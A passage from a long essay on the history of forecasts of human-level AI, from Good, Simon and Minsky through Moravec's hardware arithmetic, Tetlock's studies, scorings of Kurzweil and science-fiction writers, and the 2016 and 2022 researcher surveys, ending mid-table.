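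Good was unusual in giving ranges. His 1959 guess, in the IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), works out to roughly 13 to 30 years. The range assumed that the machine would arrive within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he argued that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more but would probably be possible, and one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. He put the price at 10 to the power of 8.7 dollars, plus or minus 1 in the exponent, or about $500 million with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. This estimate was more precise than his knowledge of lizards or babies justified. His central date was 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970.

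Minsky's 1961 statement is hard to fault because he said only that machines "may" surpass us. But in 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He had also told a panel in 1961 that an IBM 704 might be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, although he doubted it. According to a comparison Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 Samsung phone was 2.9 million times faster than that computer.

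### Two quotations that need correcting

Simon's most famous prediction, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", is usually dated to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. He first published it in 1960, in an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. In the sentence after the prediction, he wrote that people would keep the jobs in which they still had an advantage: driving earth-moving equipment, other work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving, and services that depend on meeting people face to face.

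He relied on comparative advantage, the economic idea that workers should do what they are *relatively* best at, even if someone else is better at everything. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and moves earth twice as fast. If such machines are scarce, their owners will use them for accounts and hire people to move earth.

Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting anything like HLMI. In the survey sense he wasn't, because HLMI requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people. But his forecast was still wrong. He wrote that machines would be *technologically* capable of any human work, and by 1980 they were nowhere near it. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the essay's forecasts about the division of labour between people and machines hold up remarkably well.

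The other quotation comes from Brad Darrach's November 1970 *Life* magazine article about a robot called Shakey. According to Darrach, Minsky told him that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away and that it would reach genius level within months of learning to educate itself. Armstrong and colleagues cite the article as their example of a claim that AI was imminent.

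Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and later called it "made up". There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could spend months exploring the moon, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the project, said Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office even though the team had never shown him the robot working.

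Minsky's actual view in 1970 is less clear. He later said that he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but the earliest version of that estimate Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977. The 1967 statement is the better example of Minsky's overconfidence, because it is genuine and bold enough to make the point.

### What other researchers expected

Most early papers on AI gave no date for human-level AI. Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write about timing. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that a machine can imitate only what someone can describe exactly, and that nobody could describe the brain that way. He thought that recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components shared each function. Two years later he wrote that smarter-than-human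 machines were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

At the 1961 panel, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, replied that he was not at all convinced. When Minsky offered to bet on what the IBM 704 would eventually do, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to collect.

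The first survey dates from 1972. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence:

- 27 per cent said within 20 years, or by 1992.
- 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, or between 1992 and 2022.
- 42 per cent said in more than 50 years.

The first group was wrong. The typical respondent expected to wait much longer than Simon or Minsky had suggested. But the survey can't show how many people shared their optimism in 1960, because the field had had several disappointments by 1972. The organisers don't seem to have asked respondents how confident they were, so we can't measure their calibration.

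People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and colleagues found some support for this in 95 dated forecasts published between 1950 and 2012. Over a third predicted human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, and the share was the same for experts and non-experts. But the collection is a poor sample of expert opinion. Of the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser classified, only five were made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 came from futurists who knew one another through a few mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

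### Chess, toy problems and combinatorial explosion

Early forecasters gave chess special importance. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought explaining great chess would mean reaching the core of human intellectual behaviour. This was a proxy-task error, which means treating success at one task as a measure of a much wider ability. The inference is often reasonable with people, because the memory and concentration a strong chess player uses at the board also help her learn to keep accounts or follow a recipe. But a machine may play equally well by a method that is useful only for chess.

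Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, disagree about how much that speed mattered. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster, attributed the win to brute calculation. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata pointed out that IBM had only doubled the machine's speed since its match against Kasparov the year before. With four or five continuations to consider at each turn, doubling the speed lets a program look ahead about half a turn further. They therefore gave most of the credit to better chess knowledge, such as a large library of openings. Neither fast calculation nor a library of openings would help a machine work in a kitchen, however, and Simon and Munakata agreed that computers remained far behind people in complex everyday surroundings.

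The founders also underestimated how fast the number of possibilities grows as problems get longer. Researchers call this growth combinatorial explosion. If a program needs a plan of twelve steps and has ten options at each one, there are 10¹², or a trillion, possible paths. A computer that checks a million paths a second would take eleven and a half days to try them all. A plan of twenty steps would take it about three million years, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, playing perfect chess by checking every possibility would mean examining 10¹²⁰ games.

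To limit the search, Simon and Newell used heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising options. If a rule cuts the options at each step from ten to two, there are only 4,096 paths after twelve steps. But if only one path is correct and the rule keeps the right option nine times out of ten, the program has only a 28 per cent chance of still having that path after twelve steps. Good rules were fairly easy to write for symbolic logic but much harder to write for chess. Simon and Newell's own chess program needed more than an hour for each move and lost to a ten-year-old.

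Many of the early successes came on problems that the researchers had already simplified. BACON, a program Simon worked on in the 1970s, rediscovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to go round (P). Simon told Stewart that the program divided two quantities if they rose together and multiplied them if one rose as the other fell. D and P rise together, so it tried D/P and then D²/P. D/P falls as D²/P rises, so it multiplied them and got D³/P², which is the same for every planet. BACON needed three tries to find a law that had taken Kepler ten years. But Simon's team had already chosen the right two quantities for it, and deciding what to measure is much of the work in science.

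Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, from around 1970, could follow an instruction to pick up a big red block in a simulated world of blocks, but it could not apply the concepts "big" and "red" anywhere else. Researchers hoped to expand such toy worlds gradually to cover the real one. This proved very difficult, partly because programmers had to write down the knowledge the machine needed, and people often don't know how they do things. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, quotes the researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who wrote that when a person picks out a pattern, the basis of the classification "is unknown even to himself". If so, the Dartmouth conjecture about precise description might be true in principle but of little help to a programmer.

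### Dreyfus and the government reviews

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made several of these points in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He described a cycle in AI research of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He argued that people use context to understand ambiguous sentences and unconscious processes to recognise objects, and that computers did neither. Armstrong and colleagues, like Muehlhauser, think he was largely right about the AI of the 1960s, and for the right reasons.

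Dreyfus was wrong about what would follow. He suggested that computers might be close to their limit, distrusted heuristics, and wrote that nothing could yet be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would eventually have to consider machines that weren't digital. The AI systems that now translate and converse all run on digital computers. Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus on the grounds that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of the day. Armstrong and colleagues, however, think the report strongly suggests a limit on digital computers in general. Like Rutherford, Dreyfus seems to have judged known methods soundly, then drawn a much less sound conclusion about future ones.

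Simon liked to add that Dreyfus, who had gladly reported the ten-year-old's victory, soon lost to a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. The loss embarrassed Dreyfus, but he was not a chess champion, and no program beat the world champion in a match for another thirty years.

It is less certain whether anyone should have listened to Dreyfus in 1965. Armstrong and colleagues think it was reasonable not to, since he had no expertise in computing and contradicted nearly everyone who did. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed Simon and Minsky after fifteen hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after forty. He admits that he can't know this, having read Dreyfus with fifty years of hindsight. But people could have been cautious without trusting a philosopher, because Shannon, who knew as much about computers as the optimists did, had already said that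 nobody could describe the brain exactly enough to copy it.

Governments began to lose patience soon afterwards. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to in the immediate future. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. The committee's forecast was correct, though that doesn't settle whether cancelling the research was wise. Today's translation software doesn't contradict the forecast, which covered only the immediate future.

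In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government. He especially criticized researchers for failing to take combinatorial explosion seriously. The government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Histories often describe this as the start of the first "AI winter", but Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory growing explosively when he arrived in 1974, and the AI scientist Nils Nilsson called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

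### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Funding returned around 1980 with a different promise, based on expert systems. These are programs built from rules of the form "if this is so, do that", which their makers usually get by questioning a specialist. R1, one of the first to succeed commercially, helped the computer maker DEC configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had a hundred expert systems in use and five hundred in development. In eight years the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions.

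Muehlhauser thinks the expert systems boom was mainly about selling useful, narrow programs, though critics who describe AI as a long series of failed promises of human-level machines usually include it. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three dates for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and none of them had much to do with expert systems. The systems worked up to a point, but they couldn't learn, so people had to keep adding and correcting rules. Many of the companies failed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after breaking promises about products and profits.

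Some of the field's senior figures had predicted this. In 1984, Minsky and Roger Schank said that the systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. The same year, Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning that expectations were too high and that researchers had to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI winter". The phrase therefore began as an accurate warning that insiders gave near the top of the boom, against their own commercial interest.

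The organisers of Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, made the most ambitious promise of the period. They planned to spend ten years building computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. In response, American companies set up a joint research consortium, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. By 1992 the Japanese researchers had spent roughly $400 million and built much of the promised hardware, including working parallel computers designed for logical inference. But ordinary computers had become so much faster that few customers wanted specialised ones, and the machines still could not converse as hoped. The organisers had wrongly expected that faster logical inference would produce intelligence and that cheaper machines would not catch up.

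### Moravec's arithmetic

Two of the three human-level forecasts from those quiet decades came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extrapolated the growth of computing power. He also observed that reasoning needs little computation while seeing and moving need an enormous amount, which is now called Moravec's paradox. Computers of the 1950s could prove theorems in logic, but a robot of 1970 struggled to navigate a corridor. Moravec argued that people see and move without noticing the effort because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. The founders had judged a task's difficulty for machines by its difficulty for people.

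Hans Moravec set out his best-known calculation in a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* The calculation starts with the retina because researchers understood roughly what it does.

1. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
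3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

AI programs in 1998 could typically use about 500 million instructions a second. Reaching 10¹⁴ would take 200,000 times as much computing power, or between 17 and 18 doublings. That takes until about 2016 if computing power doubles every year, or about 2024 if it doubles every 18 months. Moravec expected cheap machines of the necessary power in the 2020s.

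The second and third steps are rough, but this has a limited effect on the forecast date. Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by counting connections between neurons. His figure is 200 times Moravec's, but it moves the date by only eight to eleven years, because exponential growth soon makes up for a large error in the target.

A bigger problem is that the arithmetic gives a date for hardware, and readers took it as a date for intelligence. They had to assume that suitable software would follow. Moravec argued that it would, because AI programs had tended to improve whenever researchers got faster machines. But Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that yield to steady work from those that need a new idea, and compare the second kind to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to prove since the nineteenth century. Progress through steady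 work is fairly predictable, and the growth of computing power is perhaps the best example. If human-level AI also needed several new ideas, trends in processor speed could not show when someone would have them.

The hardware forecast was about right. In 2022 a graphics card costing less than $2,000 could do nearly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, but no available program could make it think like a person. The AI systems that began to converse and write code around then depended on new ways of training neural networks, and on far more computation during training than Moravec's figure for running a brain. After 2012, forecasters who based their predictions on computing power therefore tried to estimate how much it would take to train such a system as well as to run one.

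## The first attempts to score technology forecasts, 1984 to 2022

The famous forecasts by Simon, Minsky and Rutherford are far too few to show how often forecasters are wrong. In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting a much larger set of forecasts, about politics. Researchers who scored technology forecasts mostly took them from old books and articles, so they had to decide years later what each statement had meant.

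### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock became interested in forecasting when he heard Soviet specialists discuss Mikhail Gorbachev. Neither liberals nor conservatives had expected such a reformer, but afterwards both said his rise fitted what they had believed all along. Tetlock therefore asked experts for probabilities before the events. Over about twenty years, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living gave him about 28,000 forecasts. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

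Most questions had three possible answers, such as that a country's economy would grow faster, grow more slowly or carry on as before. On average, the experts were roughly as accurate as someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance. They were also overconfident. Outcomes they called impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of the outcomes they called certain did not happen.

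Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends will continue, did better than the experts. Tetlock found no subject on which experts clearly outperformed such crude extrapolation, and formal statistical models did better still. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-informed outsiders.

The better forecasters differed from the worse ones mainly in how they reasoned. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" for people who explain most things with one big idea and "foxes" for those who combine many partial explanations and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities. The experts the media consulted most also tended to be less accurate than obscure ones.

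Tetlock's experts, whose results people often cite against AI forecasters, had an easier task in one respect. Tetlock could list the possible outcomes in advance, and similar events had happened many times before.

### Scoring lists of inventions

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For a 2002 paper, Richard Albright had a panel judge which of them had arrived by then. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, puts the share of accurate forecasts at about 45 per cent. The panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications to be correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright attributed the success in computing to long, steady trends in the underlying technologies. Moravec's hardware forecast was about right for the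 same reason.

Muehlhauser and Karnofsky interpret the 45 per cent hit rate differently. Muehlhauser takes "very likely" to mean 90 to 95 per cent, and concludes that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. At 90 per cent, their Brier score would be about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every innovation a 50 per cent chance. Karnofsky agrees that they were overconfident but thinks they still showed some skill, because naming a hundred inventions of which nearly half appear within 33 years is harder than calling a coin toss. Both can be right, since a forecaster can pick good candidates and still be far too confident in them.

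In a 2013 paper, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Shannon Fye and three colleagues tested whether accuracy falls as people look further ahead. They checked whether and when each predicted event had happened, and compared the results with nine features of the forecasts. Only the method and the distance in time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. However, forecasts based on expert opinion had the largest share of events that eventually happened. Fye and her colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. They also found that forecasters were as likely to name a date too late as too early, which doesn't fit the idea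 that technology forecasting is mostly hype.

Karnofsky mentions two other papers, with overall hit rates of 76 and 37 per cent, but he had read only their abstracts. He warns that such numbers mean little without a sense of how hard the predictions were. Someone who predicted in 1990 that computers would get cheaper deserves less credit than someone who predicted what people would use them for.

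### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the source of the statistics behind the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 could be given a date for human-level AI. Two researchers had compiled the database for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

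Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year, using the middle of any range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. This involved some guesswork, and small differences in wording could matter. People who say AI will come "in about 100 years" or "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but taking the middle of a range could put their dates fifty years apart.

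The forecasts often differed by fifty years. Even so, 21 of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. One suggested explanation is that such a date is close enough to make researchers' work seem important but far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong before they retire.

Another explanation is the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases. Only 12 of these forecasts (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law were true, older people should also expect a much shorter wait than younger people, but a later, corrected version of the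 same collection shows almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (r = −0.017). This version is the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The law seems to be false for AI, though forecasters could still be engaging in some other kind of wishful thinking.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable forecasts, came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column labelled "expert authority", which recorded how someone had reached a forecast. An AI researcher who gave reasons or used a model could be classed as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions as an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Brad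 Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article with the disputed Minsky quotation, was classed as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by what the forecasters did for a living:

| Group | Forecasts of 10 to 25 years | Forecasts of more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
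| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts no longer look alike. People working on general intelligence were much more optimistic than other AI researchers, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. Armstrong still saw a tendency towards forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but he called the data incredibly sparse. The tendency is also weak among ordinary AI researchers.

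The collection is also small and unrepresentative. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and some entries that were not about general AI, and added a few that were missing, which left 65 forecasts. About 70 per cent of these came from the early AI scientists, mailing-list futurists and blog interviewees whom Muehlhauser (2016) counted, and he suspected that the searchers had found what was easy for them to find. They worked for MIRI, which had created the website that published most of the interviews, and one of MIRI's founders had been active on the mailing lists. Searchers who knew more machine-learning researchers might have found quite different dates. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, AI Impacts reported in 2018 that around 1,300 public predictions existed.

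Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole collection with 15 forecasts that had already failed. Both sets predicted AI about equally far ahead, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1990 forecast of AI by 2060 could not be on the list, however bad it was, so the failed forecasts should have had shorter horizons than the rest even if forecasters had not changed. The similar horizons therefore suggest that the old forecasts differed from the new ones in some way. But when AI Impacts compared forecasts from before and after 2000, it found them fairly similar, apart from six made before 1980 that were unusually optimistic. That similarity gives some support to Armstrong and Sotala's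 worry, though not for the reason they gave.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil is easier to score than most futurists because his 1999 book gave long lists of predictions for particular years. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers judge his predictions for 2009, and 42 per cent of the verdicts were favourable. The researchers called the predictions "surprisingly good" but described his self-assessment as very inaccurate.

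Kurzweil did much worse on his predictions for 2019. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers assessed. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. The drop is consistent with accuracy falling with distance, since these predictions looked twenty years ahead and the earlier set looked ten. But several of the failed predictions were about virtual reality, including one that fully convincing artificial touch would be widely available, so the failures were not independent of one another.

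The software engineer Dan Luu graded Kurzweil far more harshly in *futurist predictions*. An admirer had cited a list on Wikipedia to claim that Kurzweil's predictions were 86 per cent accurate. Luu checked the predictions on that list as written and found 7 per cent correct.

Luu also objected to Karnofsky's use of the 2019 results. Karnofsky had added "true" to "weakly true" and described Kurzweil's record as between "mediocre" and "fine", but Luu thought that anything less than "true" should count as false. He pointed out that 12 per cent was the share of the volunteers' verdicts that were "true", which is different from the share of predictions that came true. If each volunteer had called a different 12 statements out of a hundred true, the total would still be 12 per cent, even though most volunteers would have rejected any given statement. Luu averaged the verdicts on each statement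 and found that only 3 of the 105 averages were closest to "true".

*dan luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to his post, objects that an average gives too much weight to a few volunteers who read a statement differently from everyone else. By the median verdict, 6 statements were true, and by the most common verdict, 14 were. Kurzweil was wrong about most of 2019 by any of these counts, but the same verdicts give different hit rates. His rate is 3 per cent by the average, 6 per cent by the median, 13 per cent by the most common verdict, and 24 per cent if all the verdicts are pooled and the weakly true ones are accepted.

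### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted to avoid judging past thinkers by the few who became famous for being right, so he looked for people who had made many predictions but were famous for something else. He chose the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions they made outside their fiction.

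Arb's researchers gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and extracted every prediction they could find that related to technology. They marked each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty on a five-point scale. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky's main figures cover predictions with a time horizon of at least thirty years.

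| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, without the ambiguous | Same share, difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their telephones. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were trivial, such as his prediction that nobody would have invented time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

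Karnofsky judged the three writers mediocre but far from clueless. Leech (2022), writing for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, similarly concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky then argued that people should take forecasts of transformative AI more seriously than the three writers' predictions, because the AI forecasters had surveyed researchers, written long reports and practised stating probabilities. He was defending his thesis that AI could make this century the most important in history, and he was a co-head of Open Philanthropy, which had paid for some of those reports. He disclosed that connection and linked to the full data.

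There are good objections to his reading. Nobody knows what hit rate an ordinary well-informed person would have achieved, so 44 per cent can't be called good or bad without looking at the predictions, as Karnofsky admitted. The difficulty ratings were meant to help with this, but the scorers assigned them decades after the predictions were made. The top rating was described as "prescient", a word people use only for predictions that came true. This may partly explain why Asimov and Clarke did better on difficult predictions than on all their predictions together, when one would expect the opposite.

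Luu's results for other futurists are also much worse. He took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that most had been too vague, or had looked too far ahead, to score. Of those he could score, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent right, and Patrick Dixon did best with 10 per cent. Luu marked predictions strictly as written, whereas Arb had a category for near misses, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, Karnofsky's conclusion seems to depend a good deal on which futurists he chose.

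Even the number of predictions in a text is uncertain. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used AI models to repeat part of the exercise on one Asimov article. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run. In a run with a more consistent model, Spicer could match ten predictions with Arb's, and the model gave seven of them the same score as Arb had.

### Why forecasters are too confident

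Forecasters who rarely learn whether they were right have little chance to correct themselves. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when a task is repetitive, they can break it into parts, and they quickly discover their mistakes. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicted in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2015 had to wait 25 years for a single result. Armstrong and Sotala checked ten such conditions and found only one that clearly favoured AI forecasters, namely that people expect them to make some errors.

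Many forecasters ignore even the feedback they get. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the real annual increase was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had postponed the date by eighteen years, to 2029, but he was still using the same method. By contrast, when Luu scored the programmer Steve Yegge's 2004 predictions about the software industry at about 50 per cent, Yegge complained that Luu and his readers had been too generous.

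Vague wording and counting only the successes make it easier to avoid such lessons. A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 per cent right can still cite twenty successes, and few readers will look up the other 480 predictions.

Adding details to a forecast makes it easier to imagine but less likely to be true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A forecast of AI that depends on five developments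 in a row, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, has a 33 per cent chance of being right.

Bold forecasts also attract more attention than cautious ones. AI Impacts compared people who volunteered public statements about human-level AI with similar people who had answered surveys. Survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later in about half of the comparisons and similar dates in the rest, probably because people with surprising opinions are more eager to publish them. Tetlock's finding about famous experts is consistent with this.

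Caution can also produce a flattering record. When Luu wrote, the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, which Luu attributes mostly to waiting for someone to make an unrealistic claim and then taking the other side. This method is good for exposing exaggeration, but someone who forecasts only this way will never predict a great change until it is almost certain.

### Scoring an event that has never happened

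These studies are good evidence that people who forecast technology tend to be overconfident, but much weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Until it exists, every forecast of it whose date has passed is wrong, and any correct forecasts have dates still in the future. All 15 resolved forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were therefore bound to be wrong, regardless of how good the other 80 were.

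The simple rules that beat Tetlock's experts would not help much either. Predicting each year that human-level AI won't arrive in the next twelve months would have been right every time since 1950, but it will be wrong in the year human-level AI arrives, when the forecast matters. The hit rates for other inventions don't carry over, because Kahn and Wiener's success with computers and their failures elsewhere give two very different base rates, and it isn't obvious which applies to a machine that may need both cheaper computing and new ideas.

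Armstrong and Sotala concluded that AI forecasters should be much less certain about dates. That advice applies as much to people who say AI will certainly not arrive this century as to people who promise it within ten years, since one in seven of the things Tetlock's experts called impossible happened. To find out whether today's forecasters are better, researchers need them to state probabilities on questions that resolve within a few years. A 2022 tournament asked superforecasters and AI specialists to do this.

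## Forecasts in the deep learning years, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 a program called AlexNet won ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising what photographs show, by a wide margin. AlexNet was a neural network, which learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. This approach, deep learning, soon dominated AI research. Earlier forecasters had mostly expected too much too soon. In the ten years after AlexNet, forecasters more often underestimated how well programs would soon do at games and on tests, although they still predicted progress in radiology and self-driving cars much too early.

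### Go

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, people who doubted that computers could match human judgement pointed to the board game Go. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go.

The doubters had good reasons. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a Go player has about 250. Checking every sequence of four moves means looking at about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. A chess program can also roughly estimate who is winning by counting the pieces. In Go, all the stones are alike and their value depends on the pattern they form. Nobody knew how to write a rule for judging those patterns.

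Go programs began to improve quickly around 2006, when programmers had them play out thousands of partly random games from a position and choose the move that won most often. By 2014 the best could beat a professional who gave them a four-stone head start. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of these programs, told *Wired* that year that winning without the head start might take ten years, though he didn't like making predictions. Bostrom reached a similar date in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* by assuming that programs would keep improving by about one grade a year.

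AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Lee had expected to lose one game at most. DeepMind had used deep learning on both old difficulties. One network, trained on human games, picked out promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the 250 possible moves. Another estimated who would win from the pattern of stones.

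Coulom and Bostrom had sensibly projected the trend for the programs they knew, which came mostly from hobbyists and small academic teams. Then a rich company used a better method and much more computing power.

### What 352 researchers expected

Later that spring, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues began emailing researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. About a fifth of them, 352 people, replied. One question was when a program would beat the best Go players after practising on only about 50,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in a lifetime. AlphaGo had needed millions. The typical answer was 2024 or 2025.

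In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers why the researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061, but of full automation of labour only by 2138. The question about full automation followed questions about particular occupations, which may have led people to think of jobs that seemed hard to automate.

Alexander argues that most of them had never thought about the matter and formed an opinion on the spot. He cites a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals" to do so. People with firm opinions would have given the same answer to both questions.

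The survey's results also depended, more subtly, on whether a question gave a probability and asked for a year, or gave a year and asked for a probability. Respondents said AI would have a 50 per cent chance of classifying images in a certain way by 2020 when asked for the year, but gave the same 50 per cent chance when asked how likely this was by 2026. Anyone who quotes 2061 as what AI researchers believed is therefore reporting one of several answers the same people would have given to equivalent questions.

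### The same tasks, six years later

Dates for particular tasks are easier to check. The researchers had forecast dates for 32 tasks, and when Alexander scored the forecasts in 2023, he was amazed at how good they were. By his count, the panel had expected six tasks too early and six too late. Grace repeated the survey with the same wording in summer 2022. About 740 researchers replied, 45 of whom had also answered in 2016, and this time the forecasts were terrible.

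| Task | 2016 panel's date | 2022 panel's date | Year achieved, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in the language Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
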